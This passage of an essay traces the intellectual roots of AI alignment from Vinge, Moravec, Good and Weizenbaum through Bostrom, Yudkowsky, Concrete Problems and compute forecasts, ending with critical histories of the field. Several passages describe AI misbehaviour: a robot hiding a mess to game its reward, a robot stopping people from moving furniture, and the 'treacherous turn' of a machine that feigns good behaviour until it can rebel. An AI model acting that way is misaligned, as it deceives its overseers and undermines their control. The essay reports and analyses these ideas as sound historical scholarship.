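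The reference list also omits Good, although he had become the standard source for the intelligence explosion by the time of the later MIRI paper. This suggests that the idea reached Yudkowsky through Vinge and that the field credited Good afterwards.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) credits Vinge more explicitly but keeps less of his language. In the opening chapter, Bostrom calls Vinge's essay "seminal" but avoids the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "almost millenarian" air. He also gives Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine at length. In a later chapter, he names Moravec among those who argued that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too.

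In his opening chapter, Bostrom listed Weizenbaum's program ELIZA among the early demonstrations of what computers could do, but he left out Weizenbaum's warning. One page earlier, he complained that the pioneers of AI had mostly shown no "ethical qualm" about creating artificial minds, although Weizenbaum had published a book of ethical qualms in 1976. Bostrom's "mostly" leaves room for exceptions, and Weizenbaum worried more about how people would use computers than about computers taking over. Still, the chapter shows that Bostrom thought only the program worth describing there.

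*Concrete Problems* cites neither Good nor any of the four, but it does cite *Superintelligence* and an article by Yudkowsky, so any influence Vinge had on it was indirect. Amodei and colleagues placed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes in a "Futurist Community", one of several other communities working on related questions. They said that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, and that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative.

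Other evidence suggests a closer relationship. In the acknowledgements, the six authors thank Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute and Jessica Taylor of Yudkowsky's for their comments. One author, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from advanced AI. The authors were talking to the "futurists", though this doesn't mean the futurists dictated the paper. The authors also had a reason to keep some distance in print, because they wanted machine-learning researchers to take the subject seriously.

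### The other roots of machine-learning safety

*Concrete Problems* is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one thing in mind and the system did something harmful instead. It uses a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- It hides a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
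- It throws away a phone, because nobody has time to check every object it picks up.
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- It uses methods that were safe in an office on a factory floor.

The vase and the hidden mess come from giving the machine the wrong objective, and are the closest cases to Bostrom's paperclips. Amodei and colleagues also found the least earlier machine learning work on them. One remedy they considered is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The robot would then spare the vase, but it would also have a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They credited an informal version of this problem to Stuart Armstrong of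 Bostrom's institute.

The mop and factory-floor problems have a different history, because engineers and statisticians had studied both for years and the paper borrows heavily from their work. Suppose a program learns from a run of dry years how rainfall affects a crop. If each extra centimetre of rain adds the same amount to the yield, and the effects of everything else average out at every level of rainfall, then the program's estimate will also hold in wet years. Economists have many methods that rely on limited assumptions like these, and the paper suggests adapting them for machine learning. It also cites engineers who proved mathematically that an aircraft collision-avoidance system was safe.

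*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) counts 170 papers in the original survey. Roughly 20 of those come from the two "futurist" institutes or from researchers close to them, and most of the rest are ordinary machine learning, statistics and control engineering. Later work draws on still more fields. The bibliography of *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, includes studies of aviation safety and hospital care. A person could now work on AI safety for an entire career without using an idea that came from Moravec or Vinge.

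### Kept, changed or dropped

The table gives a verdict on eight ways of thinking about machine successors. "Dropped" means alignment researchers rarely use the idea, though others may.

| Framing | Verdict | Evidence | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trends | Kept | Bostrom's 1998 forecast uses Moravec's estimate of the brain | The trends give dates that people can check |
| Self-improvement | Kept | Bostrom quotes Good; Yudkowsky says he found the idea in Vinge | It implies that people must get a machine's goals right early |
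| Unpredictability | Changed | Yudkowsky repeats Vinge's comparison with a dog; Bostrom drops "singularity" | Nobody can prepare for an event about which nothing can be known |
| Competition | Changed from a reason to accept replacement into a warning | The argument matches Moravec's, but Jones and Cade had versions of it in 1966 | Companies and countries really are competing |
| Machines as children | Dropped, except by successionists | Bostrom uses the image the other way round | A trained system need not share its makers' nature |
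| Evolution with a direction | Dropped | Jastrow is missing from the field's own histories | It gives researchers nothing to build or test |
| Uploading as an escape | Changed, then mostly dropped | Hanson's essay stayed on reading lists, but as economics | AI arrived first |
| Moral refusal | Mostly dropped | Weizenbaum is missing from the same histories | He would not discuss whether the machines were coming |

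The conclusion about competition is the least certain, because Moravec's and Cade's versions are both close to the modern one, and anyone who watches two companies race to release a product could reach the idea independently.

Moravec had cast machines as humanity's children and people as parents who could retire content. Bostrom reversed the image. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his conclusion that, faced with an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb." In his version, people need to grow up, and nobody is going to take over from them kindly.

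Jastrow had argued that evolution leads upwards to silicon machines. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued that evolution explains human selfishness, self-deception and love of power, and that a machine which did not evolve would lack these traits unless somebody put them in. The argument is weaker for systems trained on human writing, because they can learn selfishness from millions of examples without anybody designing it in.

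### From the retina to the training run

Moravec's influence is easiest to trace in forecasts based on computing power. The 1998 paper that estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion instructions a second also claims more generally that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster machines. Moravec supported this with examples from his own field. A computer running a million instructions a second could follow a white line. With ten million it could track a patch of grey, as cruise missiles did, and with a hundred million it could follow a road.

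He also noticed that faster computers changed how people wrote programs. When ordinary machines reached ten million instructions a second, programs that read printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above a hundred million, the programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them learned everything that way. The rest of AI went through much the same change after 2012.

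Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the same year, took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second as the low end of a range. The high end, 10¹⁷, was based on the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire. The high estimate is a thousand times the low one, but that is only ten doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the most optimistic and most pessimistic dates are 15 years apart.

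Moravec had asked when a cheap computer could run a mind. Later forecasters measured the computing used to train AI systems, which for a neural network is far more than the computing needed to run it. Burden and colleagues report that the computing used to train the leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2012. For the period after that, they give one estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months and another, from later data, of a doubling every 5.7 months until about 2015 and every 9.9 months after that. Over five years, a doubling every 3.4 months multiplies the total by about 200,000, and a doubling every 9.9 months multiplies it by about 67.

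Even at the slowest of these rates, uncertainty about the brain matters less. Ten doublings take about eight years at 9.9 months each, and less than five at 5.7. The critics' objection that a mistake about neurons would make Moravec's date wrong by decades is therefore weaker than it once was, as long as spending on training keeps growing so quickly.

Citations, not just similar ideas, show that Moravec also influenced work at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had commissioned Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, including Moravec's estimate from the retina, and judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Ajeya Cotra used his work in a forecast published the same year. One of her methods treats childhood as a training run. A brain that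 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ operations, which developers can compare with the number used to train a model.

The method also retains Moravec's main weakness. A brain starts with whatever evolution built into it, so the computation in 30 years of experience may be much less than the total computation needed to make a mind. Cotra therefore also estimated the computing equivalent of all of evolution and got a vastly larger number. The amount needed may lie anywhere between the two.

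### What became of uploading

The extropians had hoped to upload themselves before machines left them behind. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky instead made uploading something people could request once a friendly superintelligence existed and the danger was over, so it was no longer a way to escape that danger. He imagined that this superintelligence, the "Sysop", would manage all the matter in the solar system and do whatever people asked, as long as it harmed nobody else. It would upgrade people to superintelligence on request and stop anyone from uploading another person by force.

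Other researchers treated uploads as one more kind of powerful machine. *AI risk bibliography draft*, a 2012 reading list, includes Hanson's 1994 essay and a later paper by Carl Shulman on how copied minds might combine into "superorganisms". *Superintelligence* discusses brain emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence, and Bostrom asks there whether it would be safer than the others. That is a reasonable question about a technology, but it offers little to people who hoped to be uploaded themselves.

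Interest then faded because neural networks kept improving while nobody came close to copying a human brain, so there seemed little point in planning for a world where uploads came first. The extropian hope survives in the argument that people should merge with AI gradually, through implants. This argument faces the same problem as Vinge's chess teams, in which the human partner stops contributing.

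### Why Weizenbaum stayed outside

Weizenbaum is missing from Muehlhauser's timeline, the 2012 reading list and the summary by pedrochaves. His books are still known outside the field. Computer ethicists named an award after him, and a research institute in Berlin that studies digital society also bears his name. One possible explanation is that he moved in different circles from the people who founded the alignment field. Another is that he refused to discuss whether superior machines were possible. A third is that the founders wanted to build AI and were not interested in someone who told them not to.

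Comparing Weizenbaum with Bill Joy helps to separate these. In a 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called on people to give up, or "relinquish", research into the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. That went further than Weizenbaum, who had objected to certain uses of computers. Yet Joy is on the 2012 reading list, and Yudkowsky wrote several pages answering him.

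So neither refusal nor distance from the extropians was enough to keep a writer off the reading list. Joy didn't belong to the movement, but he discussed Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts and took them seriously. The list generally included only works that analyzed at length how likely a disaster was or how to prevent one. Weizenbaum had called that debate "a losing game", so he could hardly qualify. The age of his work doesn't explain his absence, because the list includes Good's papers from 1959 and 1965.

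The wish to build AI also explains why Joy's call for relinquishment drew a reply but no followers. Yudkowsky argued that there was no "we" who could give up AI. Even if the United States and most other countries banned it, he wrote, computers would keep improving until a hostile state, then a smaller group, and finally a lone hacker could build it. He suggested that anyone who believed in relinquishment should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons. He himself advised choosing the technology one likes and speeding it up. Amodei and colleagues, most of whom worked at companies developing AI, likewise began from the view that AI would be overwhelmingly beneficial.

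Yudkowsky's argument is a good one against Joy, but it doesn't apply to Weizenbaum. If one country stops trying to invent superintelligence, another can invent it and impose the result on everyone. But if a court refuses to let a computer pass sentence, that refusal still holds when a foreign court allows it. Weizenbaum's kind of refusal requires a profession or a parliament to agree, which happens quite often. Yudkowsky came close to this point when he granted that limiting the use of a technology was at least "vaguely plausible", though his examples were cloning and genetically modified food.

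The alignment field left Weizenbaum out partly because of what he declined to discuss and partly because its researchers asked how to make a machine do what people want, while he asked what people should want a machine to do. By the field's standard, a perfectly aligned computer psychotherapist would be a success, but by Weizenbaum's it would still be a mistake to build one.

Some AI researchers used Weizenbaum against Bostrom, though for an odd reason. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom declared AI dangerous without diagnosing its methods in detail, and said of Weizenbaum and ELIZA that "at least he built it first". Building a system does help one judge what it can do. But Weizenbaum's main argument was about judges and patients, and a lawyer or nurse who had never written a program could have made it equally well.

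### Three histories

Muehlhauser wrote his timeline partly to discourage hero worship. He thought it would show how many people had contributed and how often they reached the same conclusions independently. The dates serve that purpose well, but they show only who wrote something first, not who read it. He also described old stories in newer terms. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* with the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's later name for a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. The label fits, because the program in the novel fakes its own death to grow in secret. But using Bostrom's label makes the novel look like his source, and the timeline offers no evidence that he had read it.

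A reader accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because he had left out the many intelligent people who doubted these ideas. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. Penrose had done so in his review of Moravec, and Bowden had raised an objection that Good answered in 1965. Neither Penrose nor Bowden was attacking runaway self-improvement in particular, which seems to be what Muehlhauser meant. Still, a history that includes only the people who worried will make the worry look more natural than it was.

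Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interprets the same decades as the birth of a religious movement he calls Apocalyptic AI. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his view that Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, feel trapped by slow brains and mortal bodies, and expect a glorious new world that people will enter in new bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and argues that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed it from there. His account centres on Moravec and gives Vinge only a minor role.

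The description fits *Mind Children* very well, including its plan to raise the dead. It also fits the last pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky calls the machine "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny". It doesn't fit *Concrete Problems*, which has more modest hopes, such as a robot that cleans an office without breaking a vase. Bostrom was uncomfortable with the "millenarian" air of the word "singularity", which suggests that he saw the likeness too and wanted to get away from it. Syed Mustafa Ali, writing in the same symposium, objected on different grounds, arguing that Geraci had overlooked the history of race and colonialism.

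Thelot (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the likeness. *The AI Apocalypse* sets out six stages of an end-times story, from a fallen world through prophecy and tribulation to utopia. Because AI warnings fit these stages, Thelot concludes that they matter less for policy than as a sign of ancient anxieties. But a warning can have the form of a prophecy and still be correct. Thelot illustrates the stages with an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment, yet asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers have good reason to watch for them. Judging a warning therefore requires checking its argument as well as its form.

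The most hostile history is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideals, descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, and provide the motive for building machines with general intelligence. They would prefer engineers to build testable systems with a defined purpose.

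The evidence for shared membership is strong. Yudkowsky finished *Creating Friendly AI* among the extropians, and when he posted a draft to their list in April 2001, he explained that he was circulating it "in the community first". The New Yorker described *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas that Bostrom met when he became a transhumanist. The link with eugenics also has some basis, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leader of the British eugenics movement.

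But membership of a group shows only that people were in contact, and they can still disagree about nearly everything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky met on the extropians' list and argued there about whether a superintelligence should keep humanity alive. Today the same "bundle" includes people who would welcome our replacement and people who want governments to prevent it. A field's intellectual ancestry is also a poor guide to its current ideas. Huxley's views on heredity have no bearing on whether a robot will hide a mess to earn its reward, and many people working on that problem came from statistics or control engineering.

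Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they ask why anyone should build a general-purpose mind at all. Alignment research mostly starts after someone has answered that question. Weizenbaum's followers in computer ethics kept asking it about individual uses, while Gebru and Torres ask it about the whole project.
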